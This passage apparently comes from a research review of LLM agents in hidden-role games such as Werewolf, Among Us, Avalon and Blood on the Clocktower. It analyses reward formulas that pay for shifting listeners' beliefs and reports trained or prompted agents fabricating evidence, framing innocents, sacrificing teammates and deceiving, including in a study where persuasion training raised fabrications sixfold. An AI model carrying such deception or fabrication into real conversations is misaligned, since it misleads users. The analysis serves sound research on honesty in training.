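| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The Robber's reward is highest when the other players think there is an even chance that it kept its role. The formula does not include what the Robber actually did. A Robber that swapped has to mislead the others to produce this belief, and one that did not swap has to leave them unsure of the truth. The formula therefore rewards deception whenever honesty would leave the other players with a less favourable belief.

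But even the most successful deception gives the Robber a payoff of 1, which it already got when nobody could speak. In this game, clever speech can only keep the discussion from lowering that payoff.

The formula also describes only one way the vote can go. In the Robber's ideal case, α is 1/2 and the original Werewolves consider the two possible swaps equally likely. If both vote against the Robber, each expects a payoff of 0.5, compared with −0.5 in the equilibrium above. Neither gains by voting differently, so this is also an equilibrium, and in it the Robber always loses. The belief the Robber worked to create can therefore earn it either 1 or −1, depending on how the others coordinate. The analysis also takes the listeners' beliefs as given, but listeners who knew what the Robber wanted them to believe would have reason to discount its words.

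### A reward for every message

Jin and colleagues trained their agent only on the result of the game. Sarkar and colleagues wanted a more frequent signal, so they built a text version of the video game Among Us in which four crewmates play against one hidden impostor.

The players move through a small grid of rooms. Crewmates carry out tasks and can't see what happens around them while they do, and the impostor kills crewmates it finds in the same room. When somebody reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, in messages of up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text), and then everyone votes. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or expelling the impostor. Unlike Werewolf players, who have little evidence besides one another's words and votes, these players may have seen someone leave the room where the body was found.

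Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. Let *B* be the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates assign to the real impostor. A crewmate that speaks receives

*r* = *B*(after the message) − *B*(before the message)

A separate part of the training teaches crewmates to identify the impostor from what they have seen and heard. It penalises each crewmate by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the crewmate assigns to the real impostor.

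Sarkar and colleagues focused mainly on the crewmates, but they also trained impostors to test whether the crewmates' methods would still work. The impostor received the same quantity with its sign reversed, so it earned points whenever a message made the crewmates less sure of the truth. Each side trained against earlier versions of the other.

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter language model won less than 20% of its games as the crewmates, as did a 7-billion-parameter version. Reinforcement learning on the game's result alone raised the win rate, and the full method won twice as often as that. Most of the additional gain came from learning to listen, while the reward for speaking added relatively little. After several rounds of training both sides, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

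Agents trained with a belief reward can still fail to develop useful conversation. During development, when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the impostor spoke and everyone voted against whoever had spoken. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others could not rely on a private convention.

### The right culprit and invented evidence

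Trained crewmates often named the impostor and supported the accusation with what looked like observations, such as seeing a player leave the room where the body was. Sarkar and colleagues also report that crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever would convince the others. In one game transcript in the paper, a player has found Purple's body, and Green says that Red killed Blue. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and agrees that Red is the impostor. The crewmates correctly vote Red out.

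The impostors copied the crewmates' way of talking and accused others in return. In another printed game, the impostor, Pink, accuses an innocent crewmate, Orange. The remaining crewmate, Purple, has publicly accused Pink, yet Orange gets two of the three votes and Pink wins. Untrained impostors made similar counter-accusations, though less often. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the language model's ability to imitate earlier speakers, so reward training did not create this form of scapegoating.

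The accusations became more effective, and some were false. Sarkar and colleagues do not count false statements before and after training, so we can't say that lying increased. The untrained model also invented things, mostly irrelevant details about the game. The researchers add that a model this small may misremember what it saw. A false sighting would be a lie only if the model could tell that it was false.

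Win rates are not enough to answer this question either. Mirakhor (2026) compared 21 families of language models in more than 8,700 games based on Among Us. Ratings derived from win rates reflected how well models detected impostors, but did not capture the impostors' deception at all.

### Where truth enters the reward

Suppose Red is the impostor, Green is innocent, and a crewmate's accusation raises two listeners' suspicion of the accused player from 0.3 to 0.6 each. If the accused is Green, each listener's suspicion of Red also falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The table compares three possible rewards for the speaker.

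| Accusation | Reward for swaying listeners against the accused | Reward used by Sarkar and colleagues for crewmates | The same reward, minus 0.3 for invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, based on a real sighting | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Red, based on an invented sighting | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Green, based on an invented sighting | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

A reward for swaying listeners is the same for all three accusations. The crewmates' reward depends on who the impostor is, so it discourages framing Green. It does not discourage inventing evidence against Red, because whether the sighting happened does not affect the reward. An impostor that framed Green would earn +0.4. Only the last reward differs between the two accusations against Red.

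The reward that Jin and colleagues use would not distinguish the two accusations either. If both lead to the same vote, they earn the same reward, even though one is labeled "deceptive", because the label is part of the agent's choice of move and does not affect the reward.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, use a reward close to the one in the first column. A language model lists three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. A second model, the refiner, rewrites the speech, and earns more the more likely the good replies become and the less likely the bad ones:

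*R* = Σ log *P*(wanted reply) − Σ log *P*(unwanted reply)

Doubling the probability of one wanted reply adds log 2, or about 0.69, whether or not the speech is true.

In 500 games of Werewolf with mixed teams, the refiner raised the win rate of the agent based on Xu and colleagues' Latent Space Policy Optimization from 72.8% to 84.2% as the Werewolves and from 24.9% to 29.1% as the village. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, it raised the win rate of Jin and colleagues' agent on the Werewolves' side from 47.4% to 50.6%. Zhang, Ye and colleagues did not measure whether the speeches became less truthful. After their agents had learned erratically from wins and losses, Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues likewise found that agents could learn to steer votes once the reward measured their effect on the vote.

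Measuring how such a reward affects honesty requires a setting in which a program can check every claim. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A language model plays the prosecutor and has to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence, so anything else it presents as evidence is a fabrication.

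Wei and colleagues rewarded the prosecutor for the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a sceptical juror, training raised the average change from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-4B. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

They then subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic, such as fabrication or coercion, that a judging model found in a game. This cut the number of such tactics per game by more than half, but persuasion improved by about 27%, far less than without the penalty. Coercion fell more than distortion. Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but without a penalty the models soon returned to them.

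Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models knew that their claims were false, which the invented sightings in Among Us do not show. They showed each model its fabricated claims and asked whether these were facts of the case. The models accepted some as true, so some fabrications were errors rather than lies. They made this mistake more often after more training and when answering as the prosecutor. Yet when additional training taught the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, they still used misaligned tactics about as often as before. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a related pattern in assistants trained on human feedback, whose deceptive claims increased more when they did not know the truth than when they knew it was unfavourable.

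Rewards that don't measure truthfulness do not always make models less honest. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained to persuade learned to include more information and to calibrate it better. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the untrained model already deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to, and training on outcomes produced no clear increase. These rewards reinforce whatever persuades the listener, so their effect on honesty depends on which persuasive messages the model already produces and whether the listener can check them.

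## Avalon: hiding among the loyal and killing Merlin

Evil players in Avalon must seem loyal enough to join missions, and the Assassin must work out who Merlin is. Both tasks would be good tests of learned betrayal and targeted elimination, but there is much less published evidence on agents trained for Avalon than on those trained for Werewolf.

### How little training there was

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, the most substantial early system, which learned five-player Avalon through self-play and played without any conversation. Most of the language agents that followed in 2023 relied on prompts. AvalonBench, the test environment by Light and colleagues, used a prompted agent, and so did ReCon, which prompts a model to reason about its opponents' thinking before it acts.

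*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses self-play to improve written strategies without changing the language model's weights. The model writes a strategy, plays it against other versions, and revises the strategy based on where it misjudged the game. For moves, the strategy is a short computer program that estimates each side's chances, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. For speech, the strategy is a worksheet of questions that the agent answers before talking. In one worksheet, the agent drafts a statement that casts doubt on its suspects without directly accusing them.

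Each of the 30 six-player games had one person and five Strategist agents. The people won 36.7% of the time and the agents 33.3%, a difference well within the uncertainty. People's votes on proposed teams varied with their role, which helps opponents identify them. The agents voted in much the same way whatever their role, and were especially unpredictable as Merlin. The concealment they learned through self-play therefore protected Merlin, a loyal player, as well as the traitors.

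Reinforcement learning appears in this study only as a comparison. Light and colleagues adapted DeepRole and an AlphaGo-style learner, gave each 160 games of self-play in Avalon, and found that Strategist beat both. So few games provide little evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Planning without Search* (2025) instead trains a critic on recorded data. The critic describes good and bad outcomes that might follow from a plan, and a language model then re-evaluates the plan. In the printed prompts, the language model plays Merlin.

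Some work from 2026 trains the language model itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, trained Qwen3-8B on six games, including Avalon. Its Avalon win rate rose from 30% to 39%, but each figure has a margin of error of more than 9 points, and the study is about reusable skills, not deception. *AVCORP* (2026) trains a model to detect evil players, not to play as one, and the agents in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) remember earlier games but are prompted, not trained. Most evidence about treachery in trained Avalon agents therefore comes from DeepRole and the October 2026 preprint by Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues.

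### How DeepRole plays

DeepRole uses no language model or records of human games, and its reward depends only on whether it wins or loses. Any deception in its play must therefore come from the rules of the game and the learning procedure.

Five-player Avalon has 60 possible role assignments: five choices for Merlin, four for the Assassin and three for the other evil player. DeepRole keeps a probability for each assignment and updates it after every public event:

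*P*(roles | history) ∝ *P*(roles) × *C* × Πᵢ *P*(moves of player *i* | role and knowledge of player *i*)

*C* is 0 if the history contradicts the assignment and 1 otherwise. For example, if a mission fails, *C* is 0 for every assignment in which all the mission's members are good. The product at the end favours assignments under which the players' moves are likely. For instance, a player who keeps rejecting teams with evil members becomes more likely to be Merlin.

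DeepRole chooses its moves using counterfactual regret minimisation, which Xu and colleagues later used for Werewolf. Players could face at least 10⁵⁶ distinct situations, too many to search to the end of the game, so DeepRole looks ahead only to the next team proposal. There, a neural network estimates the good side's chance of winning under each role assignment. DeepRole has 45 of these networks, one for each combination of successful missions, failed missions and rejected proposals. Serrino and colleagues trained them backwards from the end of the game, using 120,000 sampled situations for each.

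DeepRole then played on a website where people play Avalon. The people could chat, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. The table gives the fifth player's win rate in each kind of group, with standard errors.

| Fifth player | Other four players | Win rate as good | Win rate as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 34.4% ± 0.7 | 65.6% ± 0.9 |
| Person | DeepRole | 25.6% ± 1.5 | 57.8% ± 2.0 |
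| DeepRole | People | 51.4% ± 8.2 | 67.4% ± 7.1 |
| Person | People | 40.3% ± 1.5 | 59.7% ± 1.9 |

Playing with four people, DeepRole did better than another person would have, whether it was loyal or evil. The advantage is about two standard errors when both sides are combined, but only about one for the evil side, which is based on 43 games. Still, DeepRole can evidently compete with people as a traitor without talking, deceiving them only through the teams it proposes, the votes it casts and the cards it plays on missions.

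### When to sabotage

An evil player who sabotages a mission loses some of the other players' trust. We can use the elimination step in DeepRole's formula to calculate how much a sabotage reveals. Suppose A is evil and fails a two-player mission with B, who is good. B now knows that A is evil. C, a good player who stayed behind, starts with six possible evil pairs among the other four players. The failure rules out only the pair made up of the other two players who stayed behind. A and B each belong to three of the remaining five pairs, so C's suspicion of each rises from 50% to 60%.

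If A instead fails a three-player mission with two good players, each of those teammates assigns only a 60% probability to A being evil. The good player who stayed behind learns nothing from the failure, because every possible pair of evil players includes someone on the mission.

| Mission that A fails | Suspicion of A among good teammates | Suspicion of A among good players who stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
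| Two players | 50% to 100% | 50% to 60% |
| Three players | 50% to 60% | 50% to 50% |

These figures are based on all role assignments being equally likely at the start and don't account for how people voted. The difference between the rows shows what an evil player gains by waiting for a larger mission. Waiting is risky, though, because after three successful missions evil can win only if the Assassin correctly guesses who Merlin is.

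DeepRole's search accounts for these drawbacks through its estimated chances of winning, so it could learn to hold back from sabotage without being programmed to. Serrino and colleagues do not report how often its evil players sabotaged missions of each size, so we don't know whether it did. In AvalonBench, by contrast, Light and colleagues programmed their simple bots to hold back. The Minion plays success when the Assassin is on the same mission, since the Assassin will fail it anyway.

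### Merlin's disguise

The clearest example of deception by DeepRole comes from a game in which it played Merlin, a loyal role. A human player who recorded the game with commentary was a Servant and had worked out who was evil after three missions. He grew exasperated as some of his teammates kept rejecting teams he knew to be safe. The good side still won, and the final reveal showed that one of those teammates was DeepRole. As Merlin, it had known all along that the teams were safe, and Serrino and colleagues interpret its votes as a deliberate show of ignorance.

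Hiding this way hurts Merlin's own side, because it misleads the Servants as well as the Assassin, and a rejected safe team may be replaced by a dangerous one. In another recorded game, a human Merlin instead repeatedly proposed teams with no evil members. Those missions succeeded, but the DeepRole Assassin identified Merlin at the end and evil won.

In these two games, DeepRole deceived its own side for that side's benefit and chose the correct victim, having learned its policy without human examples to copy. Two games are too few to show how often it does either.

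### The Assassin's odds

In a five-player game, the Assassin knows which three players are good, so a random guess among them finds Merlin one time in three. To do better, the Assassin has to notice which of them acted on knowledge that a Servant would not have.

Suppose that Merlin votes correctly on 90% of proposals, approving safe teams and rejecting unsafe ones, and that a Servant does so on 60%. A correct vote then makes a player 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to be Merlin relative to a Servant, and a mistake multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. After four proposals, player A has voted correctly four times, B three times and C twice. Their weights are

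- A: 1.5⁴ = 5.06
- B: 1.5³ × 0.25 = 0.84
- C: 1.5² × 0.25² = 0.14

Dividing each by the total gives A an 84% chance of being Merlin. Merlin can lower this figure by sometimes voting wrongly on purpose, as long as the Assassin accounts for this habit.

| How often Merlin votes correctly | Chance that A is Merlin | Chance that B is Merlin | Chance that C is Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 14% | 2% |
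| 75% | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 60%, like a Servant | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the last row the Assassin can only guess, but Merlin's votes no longer help the good side more than a Servant's would.

Chuchro (2022), in *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance*, measured the advantage in almost 6,000 five-player human games from the same website, played in a version with two extra roles. Human Assassins found Merlin 44.8% of the time. Chuchro also trained a simple classifier on four facts about each player: the number of correct votes, the number of correct proposals, whether the player's first proposal was correct, and whether the player was the first to propose the entirely correct team. The classifier found Merlin 45.9% of the time.

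The classifier and the human Assassins often succeeded in different games. In one set of 455 games, both identified Merlin in 96, about as many as expected if their successes were unrelated. At least one of them was right in 317, or 70%. The classifier had no access to the chat, so the human Assassins were probably picking up clues there while overlooking some of the evidence in the votes.

Chuchro's classifier adds up weighted facts about a voting record. It has no goals or ill will, yet it chooses a victim slightly better than people do. The rules require the Assassin to name someone, and the best choice is the player who, on the evidence, is most likely to be Merlin. A Servant deciding whose advice to follow could do much the same calculation, though with less information. A trained agent that kills Merlin is therefore performing targeted elimination, but the killing is not evidence of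 hostility toward the victim.

A high success rate may also reflect a careless Merlin. If *m* is the chance that three missions succeed and *g* is the chance that the Assassin guesses correctly, evil wins with probability

(1 − *m*) + *m* · *g*

For the simple AvalonBench bots, *m* was 0.573 and *g* was 1/3, which gives the 61.8% win rate for evil. When GPT-3.5 played the Assassin with discussion allowed, all its wins came from finding Merlin. Without discussion, its guesses were right only 8% of the time, worse than chance. Light and colleagues suspect that discussion helped because the language models speaking for the other players gave away those players' identities. When GPT-3.5 played every role, the Assassin was right in about two thirds of the games that reached the final guess.

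With perfect play and private messages, the good side can leave the Assassin with only a blind guess. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Hidden-Role Games* that, when Merlin is the only special role on the good side, the highest win probability good can guarantee is exactly 2/3 with five players and 3/4 with six. These are the chances that a blind guess among three or four good players misses Merlin, so the good side must complete its missions every time without revealing anything about who Merlin is. Private messages make this possible, and Carminati and colleagues note that the best strategies are likely to look more like cryptography than conversation. In real games, players communicate publicly, so Merlin has to help where the Assassin can see it.

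### Training on wins and losses in six games

Zhang and colleagues trained their agent on wins and losses alone in six games, including Werewolf and Avalon. Its role changed from one game to the next.

| Game | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Avalon | Rose from 0.23 to 0.39; average 0.25 |
| Secret Hitler, in which a hidden team tries to take over a government | Ended at 0.63; average 0.61 |
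| Werewolf | Peaked at 0.88; ended at 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | Ended close to where it began; average 0.52 |
| Spyfall, in which players question one another to find a spy | Ended at 0.50; average 0.40 |
| Deception, in which players use clues to find a murderer | Peaked at 0.75; ended at 0.50; average 0.48 |

In Avalon, the average over training was barely above the starting point, although the final figure was clearly higher. In Werewolf, the model lost whatever had produced its peak. Some of the instability may come from the changing roles. When GPT-3.5 played every role in AvalonBench, evil won 83% of the games, so a model's average reward could rise or fall with how often it played evil, even if it had learned nothing.

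### Training one Avalon role at a time

Zhang and colleagues removed this complication by repeating the Avalon training in separate runs, with the model playing the same role throughout each run (Assassin, Merlin, Servant or Minion). The reward still depended only on winning or losing the game, with no extra points for identifying Merlin.

| Role | What the role knows | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
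| Assassin | Who is evil | Clear, sustained improvement |
| Minion | Who is evil | Noisy, with no clear improvement |
| Merlin | Who is evil | Noisy, with no clear improvement |
| Servant | Only its own role | Noisy, with no clear improvement |

The Minion is the most useful comparison because it differs from the Assassin only in lacking the final guess at Merlin's identity. Both have the same allies, the same chances to lie and sabotage, and the same reward when evil wins. If training had made the Assassin better at deception or sabotage in general, we would expect the Minion to have improved as well. The difference in their improvement suggests that the Assassin mainly learned to find Merlin.

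The training method makes this plausible. Like He and colleagues' method, it compares games with one another, giving each an advantage

*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ

where *R* is the game's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that four games all reach the final guess and the Assassin is right in only one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct guess gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong guess about −0.6. A single decision separates winning from losing, and the training reinforces the right one strongly. A Minion's speech on the second mission has a much weaker connection to the result, so the reward for it is mostly noise.

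The Assassin's replies also became much shorter as its reward rose. Zhang and colleagues read the games and found that it often agreed briefly during discussions and votes and saved its real decision for the end. They conclude that the Assassin learned that most of its remarks mattered little. But the reward included no bonus for brevity, so it would not have favored shorter remarks if the remarks had made no difference at all. A quiet Assassin may attract less suspicion, or the change may be a side effect of the algorithm.

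The trained traitor hides by agreeing with everyone. It may lie less than the untrained model did, but we can't tell because Zhang and colleagues did not count false statements or acts of sabotage. They also measured the Assassin's overall reward, not how often its guesses were right, so some of the improvement could have come from failed missions. Because Merlin was always played by one of the fixed language models, the Assassin may have learned to spot that model's slips and might do worse against a DeepRole or human Merlin.

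### Learning to read other players

Zhang and colleagues then trained the skills separately. In one task, a model read part of a game and had to identify each player's side in Avalon or pick out the Werewolves in Werewolf. It was rewarded for correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy in Avalon | Accuracy in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
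| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Placeholder | 0.29 to 0.38 |

The preprint calls the DeepSeek curve for Avalon a placeholder until a stable run finishes. Earlier runs showed a trade-off between catching evil players and recognising good ones. If the games had five players, the other Avalon gains are also less impressive than they look, because calling everybody good would be right 60% of the time.

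Stronger evidence comes from how Qwen2.5-7B used new information. Before training, its accuracy in Avalon fell from 0.58 at the first mission to 0.41 at the third, even though it had more information by then. After training, its accuracy rose from 0.71 at the first mission to 0.80 at the third. The model had learned to use the votes and mission results that build up during a game, as an Assassin must to find Merlin. But this training rewarded only accurate beliefs, which would help a loyal player just as much.

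### Learning to steer votes

Two further tasks rewarded the model for changing what others did. In One Night Werewolf, it played a Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf survives. The model chose a player other than the Werewolf as a scapegoat and was rewarded directly when the others voted for that player instead.

In the Avalon task, the model wrote one message about a proposed team. The other players voted once without seeing the message and once after reading it. The reward depended on whether the second vote went the way the model intended and how many votes moved in that direction. Comparing the two votes separates the effect of the message from what the players would have done anyway.

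The table shows the gains between the first and last 20 training steps, apparently in percentage points.

| Model | Votes for the scapegoat | Votes kept off the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's team | Avalon team votes going the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 | +16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 | +21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
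| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 | +10.6 |

All five models became better at getting an innocent player voted out, but three improved only slightly. The ranking of the models is unreliable because gains in votes for the scapegoat ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points across four runs with Qwen2.5-7B. The models learned to steer the Avalon vote more easily, perhaps because they were responding to a specific team and did not have to invent a suspect.

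These results are the preprint's best evidence that training can strengthen a treacherous tactic. They also show how much the effect of training depends on the reward, since training on wins alone had produced no lasting progress in One Night Werewolf. As with other rewards for influence, the score did not depend on whether the messages were true, and Zhang and colleagues did not check whether they were.

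### Training every player on one side

In the last set of experiments, one model controlled all the players on a side, each with its own role and private information. The reward combined several scores:

*R* = λ₁ · reading + λ₂ · influence + λ₃ · useful events − λ₄ · format errors − λ₅ · leaks

The weights λ set how much each part counts. "Reading" measures whether the agent's beliefs about hidden roles are correct, and "influence" measures whether other players follow its lead. Useful events are those such as voting out an opponent. A leak occurs when the agent reveals private information publicly.

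For hidden players, this formula would reward treachery quite directly. Zhang and colleagues define a Werewolf's influence as making villagers suspect each other or spare the Werewolves, and the penalty for leaks would discourage confessions. But their detailed tests cover the village side, where influence means persuading others to vote out a Werewolf.

| Game | Win rate at the start | Win rate late in training |
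|---|---|---|
| Six-player Werewolf | About 0.25 | Nearly 1.0 |
| Nine-player Werewolf | About 0.10 | 0.95 to 1.0 |
| Avalon | Near 0 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Zhang and colleagues do not specify which side they trained in Avalon. The model's score for inferring roles rose to between 0.85 and 0.90, which suggests they trained the good side, since evil players know the teams from the start.

The gains are far larger and steadier than those from training on wins and losses. Zhang and colleagues treat the win rate as an independent check because winning itself earned no reward. But the check is not very independent in Werewolf, because the village wins by voting out the Werewolves and the reward included points for voting out opponents.

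In a better test with different opponents, the trained nine-player village played 100 games against each of nine models playing the Werewolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to find and expel traitors.

In a simpler experiment with no training, Zhang and colleagues prompted village players to form explicit beliefs about roles, to plan how to influence others, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with neither instruction, 12% when it only planned its influence, and 34% when it did both. Influence works best when combined with reading roles, because a persuasive player with poor judgement can lead its own side to vote out the wrong person.

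### The human ratings

Zhang and colleagues also collected blind ratings of complete nine-player Werewolf games, comparing villages played by the original model with villages played by the trained one. Each version received 89 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
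| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The trained model scored higher on every quality, although the difference in human-like play could be due to chance. Even its best average was below the middle of the scale, and its players still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly.

The preprint doesn't make clear how many of its 178 ratings came from people. It attributes all of them to invited human participants, but it also describes a check for overlap between the "scalable evaluator" and one of the opponents, Qwen3.7-Plus, which implies that a language model rated some of the games. The scalable evaluation covered 74 matched pairs (148 games), so people may have supplied as few as 30 ratings.

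The raters also saw every player's role and the village players' private reasoning, which no one playing the game would see. Their scores measure how sensible the play looked to an informed observer, not whether it would fool or persuade a person in the game. Because the trained model played only on the village side in these games, the ratings do not measure how convincing it would be as a traitor.

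## How models behave as traitors without game training

Prompted agents, whose weights never change, show how much a language model deceives and betrays in a hidden-role game before any reinforcement training on it. Recent experiments tested such agents in Avalon, in a shortened form of Mafia and in Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The models had no known training on these games, but when they played on the hidden side they bluffed, framed innocent players and sometimes gave up a teammate.

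### Avalon with memories of earlier games

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Suveen Ellawela had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon. In the longest series, five players with fixed names played 50 games in a row and drew new roles each time. After every game, the program revealed all the roles, and each agent wrote a short note on its own play and on each other player. The agents read these notes before later games.

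Ellawela counted the words that the agents used for one another, and gives the counts by role for three of the players.

| Player | "Straightforward" when good | "Straightforward" when evil | "Subtle" when good | "Subtle" when evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

With random roles, a player should be good in about 30 of the 50 games and evil in about 20, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap in the counts for "straightforward". But the agents wrote these notes after the evil players were revealed. An agent told that Bob was a traitor may call a vote "subtle" that it would otherwise have called "straightforward", so the counts are weak evidence that Bob's play changed.

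To measure reputation, Ellawela ranked the players by the favourable words they had received in the first 20 games. Over the next 30 games, the top two got 46% more places on approved mission teams than the bottom two (150 against 103). The gap was still 38% when Ellawela excluded the times leaders chose themselves. All five players were the same model, so none was inherently more honest than the others. Their reputations must have come largely from the roles they happened to draw and the notes that followed.

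Trust of this kind would help a well-regarded player the next time it drew an evil role, and the agents were aware of the danger. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap if either of you rolled evil this time." Ellawela does not report whether trusted players sabotaged more often or waited longer. In two matched series of 60 games, the evil side won 40 with memory and 48 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that memory helped the traitors.

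The timing of sabotage varied with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Ellawela counted the five-player games in which evil players let early missions succeed to build trust. This happened in none of six games at low effort, five of six at medium and four of six at high. In a larger set of low-effort games the figure was 27 of 76, or 36%, so none of six probably understates the low-effort rate. Still, the medium and high games together gave 9 of 12, and the gap between that and 27 of 76 is larger than chance would usually produce.

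In one medium-effort game, Eve let missions 1 and 3 succeed before sabotaging a later one. Both are two-player missions, where sabotage reveals the most about who the traitor is. An agent can therefore learn to time sabotage well by thinking for longer, without any training on the game.

The same model was much worse at finding Merlin. Ellawela's percentages for the 60 low-effort games with memory imply that the Assassins guessed correctly 5 times out of 25, while random guessing would have been right about 6 times. They did better in the 18 games that compared levels of effort, but they made only three or four guesses at each level. Finding Merlin is also the only Avalon skill that clearly improved when Zhang and colleagues trained each role on wins and losses.

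Whenever one of Ellawela's evil agents spoke, its prompt included the instruction "Remember to deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy." The prompt for playing a mission card was more neutral and asked only for a strategic choice between success and failure. The agents therefore lied partly because they were told to, but they decided to wait without being instructed to.

### Conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

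In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes 386 games between much newer models. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone every night. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. Most players have a special power. Players can also talk in private, so the evil team can agree on its lies.

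OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest player. Its rating implies it would win about 92% of games against Claude Opus 4.6, a model released seven months earlier.

In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon posed as the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. One of its teammates, whose power worked even after death, whispered that the Demon should accuse it. The teammate called itself "expendable" and pointed out that the Undertaker, a good player who learns the roles of executed players, might then confirm the accusation. The village executed the teammate, the Undertaker announced that it had been evil, and the Demon became the most trusted player at the table. The Demon kept killing good players at night until its side won.

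In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution gives evil an immediate win. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but another evil player would become the new Demon if the old one died. That player joined the calls to execute the Demon and added that if the execution did not end the game, the Saint must be lying and should die next. The Saint was sure the game would end and called this a fair deal. The Demon used its last words to urge the village to keep to the deal.

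The heir's plan combined a teammate sacrifice, the scapegoating of a player known to be innocent, and targeted elimination, since the heir chose the Saint because of the Saint's role. The heir gave up little by sacrificing the Demon, who was going to die anyway. Similarly, a Werewolf who votes against a partner loses least when that partner is already doomed. In both games the survivor betrayed the good players who trusted it, but it is hard to say that it betrayed the sacrificed teammate, who took part in the scheme both times and proposed it in the first game.

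Patel picked these games because the play impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. The planning he describes concerns executions by vote, and his account of the first game gives no reasons for the Demon's choice of victims at night.

Patel adds that the games show limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning. The Saint's answer may be an example, because the model playing that role agreed in advance to an execution that would lose the game and did not consider the possibility of a second Demon.

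Better lying explains only part of the improvement in ratings. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level when playing evil, and that OpenAI's advantage came from playing good, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. Clocktower Radio, a separate ranking for the same game, gives nearly identical ratings to two models with quite different results on each side. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%. This difference could be luck, since the models played only 34 and 26 matches.

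### Separating the liar from the listener

A traitor can win because it lies well or because its victims are gullible. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) introduces a game called Mini-Mafia to separate these two explanations. It has four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. In every game, a randomly chosen villager dies during the night and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then hold two rounds of discussion and vote. Since the mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, the remaining villager decides the game.

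Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, as

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where *m* is a score for the mafioso's deception, *d* a score for how effectively the detective discloses the truth, and *v* a score for the villager's detection. These are some values for *p*:

| | *v* = 0 | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafioso more convincing, *m* − *d* = 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 73% |
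| Detective more convincing, *m* − *d* = −0.5 | 50% | 38% | 27% |

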